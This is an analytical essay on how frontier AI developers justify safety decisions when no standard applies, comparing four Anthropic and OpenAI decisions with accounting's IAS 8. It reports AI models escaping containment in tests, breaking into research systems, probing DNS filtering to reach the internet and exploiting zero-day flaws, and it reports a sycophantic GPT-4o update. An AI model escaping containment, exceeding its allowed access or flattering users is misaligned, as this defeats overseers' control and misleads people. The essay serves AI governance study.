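# How AI developers can make defensible safety judgements when no standard applies

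## What is a safety decision without an applicable standard, and what makes one defensible?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones. Such models can do serious harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the year to November 2026, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The developer therefore has to judge repeatedly whether a model is safe enough for the next step it plans to take with that model.

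In older branches of engineering, standards settle much of the question of what is safe enough. An engineer who designs a pressure vessel can look up how thick the wall must be. An *applicable standard* is a law, regulation or recognised technical standard that covers the decision at hand and specifies what is sufficient. Frontier AI has few such standards. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), reported that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. The institute hopes to help establish good practice that could "later inform formal technical standards", which suggests that those standards are still some way off.

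### The decisions

AI developers repeatedly have to decide whether to continue a training run, let staff use a model, release it, restrict it, or withdraw it. OpenAI faced several of these decisions within a few months in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI in July paused access to a model built for long tasks, because limited internal use had exposed kinds of failure that its tests had missed. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence about how its models behave.

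*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research from this kind of caution, and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. A developer cannot simply stop whenever it is unsure, so it needs a way to decide how much assurance is enough.

The dangers also change from stage to stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has separate measures for research, internal use and release. During research, the main task is to contain the model in a sealed computing environment. Once staff use the model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. On release, the company must also guard against misuse by very large numbers of people. The last stage is to restrict or withdraw the model when a judgement has failed or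 soon will. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they meet EU law, lists the options of holding back, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Recall works only while the developer controls the model. Once the public has downloaded the model's parameters, nobody can recall those copies.

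### Frameworks, thresholds, system cards and safety cases

Some developers have published their own policies for these decisions, called *safety frameworks*, which specify which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies contain *capability thresholds*, which are levels of model ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

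OpenAI, for instance, has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The company must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. In September 2026 the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first it had placed at Critical, for cyberattack. Most thresholds are verbal descriptions like these, so somebody still has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical test scores, while Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible.

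A *system card* is the document a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its tests, their results and the safeguards in place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) defines a *safety case* as a report that uses evidence and organised reasoning to argue that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will operate. A system card can list test results and leave readers to draw their own conclusion, but a safety case must show how the results support its conclusion, in steps that critics can challenge individually.

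*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. For frontier AI, safety cases remain largely a plan. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

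### Three ways a standard can be missing

- No rule covers the matter. A developer that wants to continue an experiment with a model it uses purely for research will find little help in the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which contains the duties for the riskiest general-purpose models, because the Act's definition of such models leaves out those in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
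- A rule covers the matter but sets no level. Once such a model is on the market, its provider must "assess and mitigate" the risks it could pose at the scale of the whole EU, and the article contains no figure or test for how much risk may remain.
- A rule obliges the developer to follow a policy that it writes itself. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state's frontier AI law known as SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, including its approach to thresholds for catastrophic risk, and then comply with it.

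The borders between these are not sharp. Legislators can widen a duty to cover the research experiment too, and the developer would then have an obligation but no better idea of how much safety is enough. For companies that sign it, the EU code turns a rule without a level into one they largely write themselves. They agree to define their own measurable risk tiers, justify them, add a safety margin and proceed only if the risk is acceptable by those criteria.

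When no rule covers a decision, the developer must find something else to reason from. When a rule applies but doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, the developer must choose a *risk acceptance criterion*, a stated test for whether a risk is low enough to accept. When the developer writes its own policy, it chooses the criterion and later judges its own compliance, so an outsider has to examine the policy as well as the developer's conduct.

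There is a serious case for letting companies write their own rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. Developers also hold much of the relevant expertise. California's approach therefore lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims.

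The American advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. We also worry that the law may encourage companies to write vague commitments unless somebody examines the quality of those commitments. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework, and precise commitments are easier to breach than vague ones.

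### Correct, compliant and defensible

One hypothetical developer spends six weeks testing whether its model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. It hires outside biologists to try to get such help, finds that the model gives none that is meaningful, allows a margin for cleverer users, writes down its reasoning and releases the model. Four months later, a user gets dangerous help by combining the model with laboratory software in a way no expert had foreseen. A second hypothetical developer drops its biology tests because a rival has just launched a product. Its model happens to be poor at biology, and nobody is harmed.

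A decision is *correct* if the system was in fact safe enough for what the developer did with it. It is *compliant* if the developer followed the rules that applied. It is *defensible* if a competent outsider, given the developer's written reasons and only what could be known at the time, could find it reasonable. The first developer's decision was incorrect but defensible. The second developer's decision was correct by luck, and an outsider could not have found it reasonable from an honest record of the reasons for it.

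A careless decision can comply with a developer's own framework. The second developer's release, for example, broke no commitment if its framework required no biology tests. A reasonable decision may also breach a framework, as when staff discover that a prescribed test is broken, use a better one and record why. In California the company could amend the framework instead, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Samwald and colleagues note at the start of the EU code that even full adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

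Results are too slow and too noisy to replace reasons as the basis for judging developers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a careless developer has a 5% chance of a serious incident with each release and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. If releases are independent, the careless developer has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of completing ten releases without an incident, and the careful one has about a 95% chance (0.995¹⁰). A clean record over ten releases therefore raises the odds that a developer is careful by a factor of only about 1.6. For the most serious risks, even one failure may be intolerable, so waiting for enough failures to tell the two apart is not an option.

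Whether a decision is defensible depends on what was *knowable*, not just what the developer knew, so a company cannot excuse itself by not knowing something that an ordinary test would have revealed. What is knowable also grows over time. Before July 2026, a developer might reasonably have trusted its usual tests for a model that works alone for long periods. That trust became much harder to defend after OpenAI published what those tests had missed. The word *reasonable* also leaves room for disagreement, so two competent developers could look at the same evidence, reach opposite decisions and both have a good defence.

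One objection to requiring written reasons is that a skilled writer can produce them for anything. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that rubber-stamp a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt, a critic of AI safety cases who fears that the format distorts people's thinking and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that developers preparing a proper safety case gather evidence about risk from the start of development, and that much of the AI work so far begins too late, at the point of release.

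This seems right to us, and it suggests two checks on any written defence. The first is when the company wrote its reasons, since those written before or during the decision count for more than those composed afterwards. The second is whether an argument connects the evidence to the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A reader of such a document learns that the model failed some hacking tests, but has to guess why that means it could not succeed elsewhere.

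### Who asks for the defence

A company's board asks whether the company should take a risk at all, and whether managers have enough evidence to propose it. Boards can have real power over these decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had asked for more information many other times.

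Regulators ask whether the developer met its duty and whether they can check its claims. A company that has signed the EU code must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it made the decision, including any influence from outsiders. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can examine the raw material themselves.

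A court judges the decision later, usually after something has gone wrong, and asks whether the developer behaved reasonably at the time. Judges have little law to measure this against. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". That test covers what a company said about the risk, but not whether its decision to take the risk was reasonable. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, argues that without common standards courts face greater uncertainty over liability.

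To reach any conclusion about a decision, an auditor needs *suitable criteria*, which are benchmarks clear and complete enough to judge it against. "We considered the risk acceptable" gives no benchmark, so an auditor can't test it. A developer gives the auditor much more to test by stating the requirement and supplying the evidence, as in "We required that outside experts find no meaningful help for novices, and here are their reports."

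The public wants to know what dangers it is being exposed to and who authorised them, but it has the least information. California only requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers may redact these summaries to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

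A board member who knows the staff may accept a short memo on trust, but the other readers cannot. They will want to know whether the reasons came from a rule for a similar danger, a stated objective, a competitor's habits or somebody's instinct. California expects a developer's framework to cover how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but the statute does not rank them. Accountants have a written order of sources to consult when no rule covers a transaction. Which sources should an AI developer consult when no standard applies, in what order, and how could an outsider check that it had done so?

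## How do AI developers decide now when their rules run out?

Between April 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) published their reasons for four decisions that their own rules did not clearly settle. In three of them, the company was more cautious than its rules plainly required. In the fourth, it released a model and withdrew it within days. These are not a representative sample, because a company has more reason to explain a pause or an embarrassing failure than a routine decision to carry on.

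### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold nobody could rule out

In 2025, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, matched capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025, every Claude model had run under Level 2. Level 3 adds stronger barriers against misuse and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A model needs Level 3 safeguards if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

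Anthropic could not tell whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, had dangerous capabilities that required AI Safety Level 3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that testing for such capabilities is inherently difficult, and that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. The company launched the model under Level 3 anyway and kept studying whether Level 2 would have been enough.

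Its main evidence was a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had been far enough below the threshold to qualify for Level 2. Opus 4 did clearly better on test tasks that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic assessed at the same time, showed more modest gains, and Anthropic released it under Level 2. The comparison led to different results for the two new models, which is some evidence that it was more than a formality.

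Anthropic also chose to err on the side of caution. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary, so that it could practise using them. Unnecessary safeguards would have fairly minor downsides, using a moderate amount of extra computing power and blocking some legitimate questions by mistake. For security, the company copied several measures from other careful organisations, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the model's weights.

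Anthropic's announcement leaves it unclear whether the company had to apply Level 3 protections. It states that the policy requires them if a model has reached the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. By that wording, Anthropic's failure to rule out the danger made Level 3 compulsory. But Anthropic also describes the decision as one the policy "allows", under a provision for erring on the side of caution. The difference matters because Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections later, and a company can drop a voluntary measure more easily than a required one.

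Anthropic published its reasons at launch rather than after something had gone wrong. It did not disclose which specific attacks worried it most, to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them. The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but the new filters at first dealt only with biological ones, and outsiders cannot judge whether that was sensible without knowing which attacks Anthropic had in mind.

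In February 2026 the company adopted a third version of its policy, which gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk and less to whether a model crosses a threshold. The change made the question about Opus 4 less important but did not answer it.

### The GPT-4o update and its testers' doubts

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

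The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concern severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The other tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help from the model. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, did discourage sycophancy, but no test before release measured it, so OpenAI couldn't tell whether the update met that objective.

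OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched a model update. The automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on these impressions alone, and it launched because users liked the model.

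The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It published a short explanation that week and the fuller one on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called the short version "relatively thin", but compared the longer one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

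OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call", and the decision looks weak even without hindsight. In the company's favour, it had run many tests and the testers' complaint was vague. However, approval from users is poor evidence that a model does not flatter them, since flattery is a good way to win approval. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with the kind of signal it had used to train it. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. A competent outsider with the same information could have seen before the launch that a favourable A/B test revealed little about this risk.

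In response, the company committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results are good. This rule does not specify how strong those impressions must be, so somebody will still have to weigh them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and a restriction outside the policy

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the organisations that received the model so they could look for flaws in their own products. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing.

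The policy did not require any of this. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The company was worried about hacking. In tests the model had found and exploited *zero-day* vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Earlier models had been much weaker at this. Because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, Anthropic gave defenders access to the model first.

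Anthropic is unusually frank in the system card about how much it relied on judgement. The model scored so highly on many objective tests that they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied more on trends in performance and on reports from its own staff, which it described as "inherently subjective". It also found mistakes late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model. The card names the Responsible Scaling Officer as the final decision-maker for the policy's risk assessment. The officer receives the specialists' findings after colleagues have commented on them. But the card identifies those who decided to restrict the model only as "we".

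Outsiders disagreed about it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who suspected hype and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model, the test conditions or the role people had played in the tests. A discussion titled *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* focused on the footnote, which is compatible with both of the readings offered there. One was that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous model. A commenter replied that the footnote might only mean that the danger was specific, not the general kind the policy was written for.

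Better evidence arrived within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model was more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) gave a less alarming assessment, although one of its sources pointed out that the model found more flaws than its predecessors with less detailed instructions, which lowers the skill an attacker needs.

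Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished two abilities that people had tended to treat as one.

- *Exploiting known flaws.* Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics who had found the two models roughly equal were using results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.
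- *Finding new flaws.* Here the gain was unclear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free usage, and more searching with older models might also have found many of these flaws. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor vulnerability.

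The evidence clearly supports half of Anthropic's premise. It can't show what would have happened after a general release, though Epoch AI thought wide availability would force companies to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

In June Anthropic released a more capable successor in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block hacking and biology tasks, and Claude Mythos 5, without those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. It probably did not do the same in April mainly because it was still developing the safeguards it would need for general release, as the April system card mentions. However, the card's section on the release decision does not discuss the option of releasing two versions or explain why Anthropic rejected it.

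### OpenAI's pauses and the review steps that followed

OpenAI's pauses began with a containment failure in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them during an internal test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Rules that apply on release would therefore not have covered it.

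The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold. When OpenAI announced its August pause, it believed only that its next model, Astra, *might* have reached that threshold for cyberattack. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework at the same time. OpenAI was therefore acting on a suspicion and a recent accident, under rules it already considered inadequate. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold.

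The September pause had a more precise basis. On 20 September an agent (a model acting on its own through software tools) was working on a training task that was supposed to be offline when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. It used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

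IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption, so OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This is the clearest reasoning in any of the four decisions, because the company had stated beforehand what had to be true and could recognise when it wasn't. The second assumption held, but detection only helps if somebody can then stop the model, and the quoted assumptions did not cover that.

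OpenAI gave two versions of its conditions for resuming training. Under the incident report, the company had to verify that the gap was closed and carry out more *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In the statement quoted by Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that an outsider could hardly check. Condon also describes pressure from lawmakers and technical experts to slow down, and the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving government websites. It is not known how much these things influenced the decision.

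The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI published its technical account of the new containment, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, so outside experts could not examine it until three weeks after training resumed.

In November OpenAI set out a more permanent procedure. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, and that the review covers both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, can examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the board oversees them. The company also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the systems that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose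 an incident, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides.

These steps make it clearer who must look at a decision and when, but reviewers still need a risk acceptance criterion to know how much evidence is enough to pass. OpenAI had argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and was working on a framework to codify this.

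### Where the reasons came from

The table compares the sources of reasoning that the companies gave for each decision.

| Decision | Own policy | Earlier model | General principle | Practice of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Allowed, and perhaps required, extra protection | Clear gain over Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Prepare before the danger is certain | Security measures from other organisations |
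| Release of the GPT-4o update | Discouraged sycophancy, but set no test for it | Users' preferences in A/B tests | Users' approval shows that an update is good | None given |
| Restriction of Claude Mythos Preview | Did not require it | Large gain in hacking over prior models | Give defenders a head start | None given |
| OpenAI's pauses | Critical threshold (August), failed safety-case assumption (September) | July break-out by a research model | Do not continue until containment works | Aviation and nuclear safety cases, as a model for later procedure |

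In every case, developers relied partly on comparison with an earlier model or incident. This is natural because developers know their own previous models best. But a comparison can only show whether a new model is more or less dangerous, not how much danger is acceptable, and small increases in danger from one model to the next could add up to a large one.

The companies borrowed little from other fields. Anthropic took security measures from them, and OpenAI looked to aviation and nuclear power for a form of documentation. Neither company justified its main choice in any of the four cases by citing an existing rule for a similar danger, or explained which source would take priority if two conflicted. In the GPT-4o case, the testers' impressions conflicted with the users' ratings, and OpenAI had no settled order of priority between them.

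### What an outsider cannot reconstruct

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch omits how many testers had doubts, what exactly they reported and who overruled them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to recommend safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the board committee oversees them. It is harder to establish whether the September pause went through those steps. Even its starting date is unclear. 日本時事新聞 dates the pause from 20 September, but OpenAI wrote that it stopped one run and "subsequently" paused the rest, and it announced the wider pause on 25 September.

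Outsiders also know little about the alternatives. They can't tell how close Opus 4 came to staying at Level 2, or what result would have kept it there. They also can't tell how Anthropic chose the organisations that received Mythos Preview, or what would have persuaded OpenAI to make its August pause three weeks long instead of two. Without knowing the rejected options, a reader can see that a decision had reasons but can't judge whether they were better than the reasons against it.

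Developers have a serious case for keeping this much discretion. They sometimes have to act within hours, as OpenAI did when an agent reached the internet. Publishing a detailed account of a feared attack could help someone carry it out. Developers also know their models best, and their knowledge changes quickly. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science in which the company learns from gradual deployment as well as theory. A rigid rule written before Mythos Preview might well have missed what its testers discovered.

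Critics reply that outsiders have to take unwritten reasons on trust. A company that keeps its reasons to itself can change them later, or may never have had good ones. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from the time of the Opus 4 launch, stresses that safety frameworks are voluntary and that the United States has no binding rules for frontier AI to back them up.

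The developers' arguments mostly support letting them decide, and only partly support leaving their decisions unexplained. An emergency justifies writing a short note first and a longer one later, and OpenAI published an incident report within days of the September escape. The need for secrecy is a good reason not to tell the public everything, but a company can still show the full text to people it trusts. Anthropic did roughly this with its risk report on Mythos Preview. It redacted the public version, gave the missing text to an internal review team, planned to give it to some external reviewers, and asked them all to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

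The GPT-4o episode shows that knowledge within a company can be divided. People at OpenAI noticed the problem, and the company launched the update over their doubts. Writing down why the A/B test outweighed those doubts would have taken perhaps an hour, and might have exposed the weakness of the argument before the update affected anyone outside the company.

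## How do accountants choose a treatment when no rule applies?

Accountants have a written order of priority for cases their rules do not cover, which OpenAI lacked in the GPT-4o case. It is in *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8). The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) issues this standard and the other rules that companies in much of the world use to prepare their accounts.

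An *accounting policy* is the rule a company adopts for recording a type of transaction. For example, a bank that borrows gold and lends it on needs a policy on whether to show the gold on its balance sheet. For most transactions, a standard specifies the treatment. Where none does, IAS 8 limits but does not remove managers' freedom to pick the treatment that makes the company look best.

Paragraphs 7 to 16, the core of the procedure, have applied in largely their present form since 2005. The title is newer, and the IASB moved some of the surrounding paragraphs here from an older standard, IAS 1, when it issued *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*. Companies must use the new arrangement for financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027, and may adopt it earlier.

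### The order of sources

1. If a standard specifically applies to a transaction, the company applies it (paragraph 7).
2. If none does, managers use their judgement to develop a policy that gives readers relevant and reliable information (paragraph 10).
3. In making that judgement, they must consider the requirements of standards on "similar and related issues", and after those the definitions and criteria in the IASB's Conceptual Framework (paragraph 11).
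4. They may also consider recent rules from other standard-setters that use a similar framework, other accounting literature and accepted industry practice, but only where these do not conflict with the sources in paragraph 11 (paragraph 12).

An ordered list like this is called a *hierarchy of sources*. If no specific standard applies, accountants first turn to *analogy*, which means applying a rule written for one matter to another that is similar in the respects the rule addresses. A *conceptual framework* is the set of objectives, definitions and criteria that a standard-setter uses to derive specific rules.

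Paragraph 7 requires a company to follow a specific rule where one applies, even if the IASB's own Conceptual Framework points to a different answer. The *Guide to Selecting and Applying Accounting Policies* (2019), published by the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the IASB, gives the example of a government levy on every company that earns revenue in 2021, with the amount based on its 2020 revenue. One company trades throughout 2020 and makes its first sale of 2021 on 3 January. Under the Conceptual Framework, if the company has no practical way to avoid trading in 2021, its debt to the government builds up during 2020. But a specific rule on levies dates the debt from the event that triggers payment, which here is the first sale of 2021, so the company records nothing until 3 January.

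True gaps are also rarer than managers might think. IAS 37, the standard on provisions, covers every liability of uncertain timing or amount that no other standard covers. And a standard that covers a type of deal also covers such deals between sister companies, unless it expressly excludes them.

A company may depart from an applicable rule only in "extremely rare circumstances", when following the rule would mislead readers so badly that it would defeat the purpose of the accounts. Even then, it may depart only if the local regulatory framework does not prohibit it. The company must name the rule, describe the treatment the rule requires, explain why that treatment would mislead readers, and show the departure's effect on each figure. Under IAS 8, if other companies in similar circumstances follow the rule, the company must also rebut the presumption that following it would not mislead.

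When no standard applies, paragraph 10 of IAS 8 sets the aim, which is to produce relevant and reliable information. Information is relevant if it bears on the economic decisions of the people who read the accounts. It is reliable if it represents the company's position faithfully, reflects the economic substance of a deal and not merely its legal form, and is neutral, prudent and complete. IAS Plus' *IAS 8*, notes on a 2011 meeting of the committee that interprets the standards, records the committee's view that paragraph 10 is the principle and paragraphs 11 and 12 are the process for applying it. A manager who has worked through every source in order therefore still has work to do if the resulting figures mislead.

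Paragraph 11 requires managers to "refer to, and consider the applicability of" its two sources. The same phrase appears in newer sustainability standards. The IFRS Foundation's *Using ISSB Industry-based Guidance when applying ISSB Standards* (2025) explains that, under those standards, a company cannot disregard the source but may conclude after looking at it that it does not fit the company's circumstances.

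One argument for ranking analogy above the framework is that a specific standard already applies the general concepts to a real problem, so two companies that start from it have less room to differ. The disadvantage is that a standard may contain a compromise. If an obligation closely resembled the levy but fell outside every standard, a company would look first to the levy rule and might copy a treatment that departs from the framework. Paragraph 10 gives some protection by requiring that the borrowed treatment still produce a faithful picture.

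*Industry practice*, meaning what other competent organisations in the field do whether or not anyone requires it, comes last and is optional. Other standard-setters' rules are also optional. An earlier draft would have made managers consider them, and IASB's *Pronouncements of other standard-setting bodies* (2020) records the objection that on some topics this could have meant working through all of the American rules. That these sources are optional matters less than the requirement that they not conflict with higher-ranked ones. If every bank in a city kept borrowed gold off its balance sheet, that custom could not justify the treatment where an applicable standard on a similar issue indicated that the gold belonged on it.

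### Gold loans: several standards that nearly fit

A bank borrows gold from one party and lends it to another for the same period at a higher fee. Each borrower becomes the legal owner of the gold and must return gold of the same quantity and quality at the end. No cash changes hands at the start. Someone asked the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which answers questions about how the standards apply, whether the bank should record an asset for the gold or for its right to get gold back, and a liability for its duty to return gold.

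The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Commodity loans* (2017) observed that the loan it considered might not fall clearly within any standard. The IFRS Foundation's guide goes through the standards that might apply, and most of those that don't apply contain rules for something similar.

| Standard | Why it may not apply | What it covers that is similar |
|---|---|---|
| Leases | The borrower may return different gold, so there is no identified asset | A company that leases an asset and sublets it |
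| Financial instruments | Gold is a commodity, and these contracts lend it rather than buy or sell it | Financial assets lent under an agreement to return the same or much the same asset |
| Inventories, with revenue | The bank does not hold the gold for sale or use it in production | Goods that a company buys, or sells with an agreement to repurchase |
| Provisions | The date and the quantity are both certain | Nothing that the guide lists |

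Because the bank's accountants have found similar standards, they must start from those rather than from the framework. Under the framework's definitions, the bank might record its right to receive gold as an asset and its duty to return gold as a liability. The guide warns that a policy based on similar standards might lead to a different treatment.

IAS 8 has no test for whether two issues are similar enough for the rules on one to guide the treatment of the other. For example, the lease rules cover a company in the middle of two contracts, which is the bank's position. But a landlord gets its own building back, whereas the bank gets back any gold of the right weight and purity. Whether that difference matters depends on why the lease rules treat the middle company as they do, and paragraph 11 doesn't require the accountant to address that in writing.

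The committee did not choose between the candidates. It concluded that commodity deals vary so widely that a narrow new rule would help few companies and carry a high risk of unintended consequences. It added that a bank should consider whether readers need extra information about how it accounts for these loans and what risks they carry.

IASB's *Commodity Loans* (2020), a paper by the board's staff, reports what the committee had heard when it asked standard-setters, securities regulators, large accounting firms and two companies about the deal. Respondents called it common in Asia, Canada and South Africa, and everyone who did so reported that companies accounted for it differently. The approaches included:

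- following the rules for financial instruments, because precious metals are easy to turn into cash;
- treating the gold like a currency, because it is interchangeable and easy to trade;
- rejecting the financial rules, because gold does not meet their definition, and in most cases using those for inventories and revenue;
- going to the Conceptual Framework to decide whether there was an asset or a liability at all.

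Companies that took the last route presumably thought no standard was similar enough, while the others thought at least one was, so they disagreed about which step of the same hierarchy applied. One respondent noted that the choice could affect how much capital regulators require a bank to hold, since some banks would record an asset and others would not. Some variety is to be expected because different terms can justify different accounting, but respondents were describing different treatments of the same kind of deal.

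In 2020 the staff still found it hard to say which commodity deals a new rule should cover. Even for loans like these, they thought more work was needed to find out which ones a standard already covered.

### Borrowing part of a standard

A bank that follows the rules for lending shares might like how they treat the asset but not the disclosures they require. In 2011 the committee considered whether a company that reasons by analogy must apply all of the other standard or may apply only parts of it.

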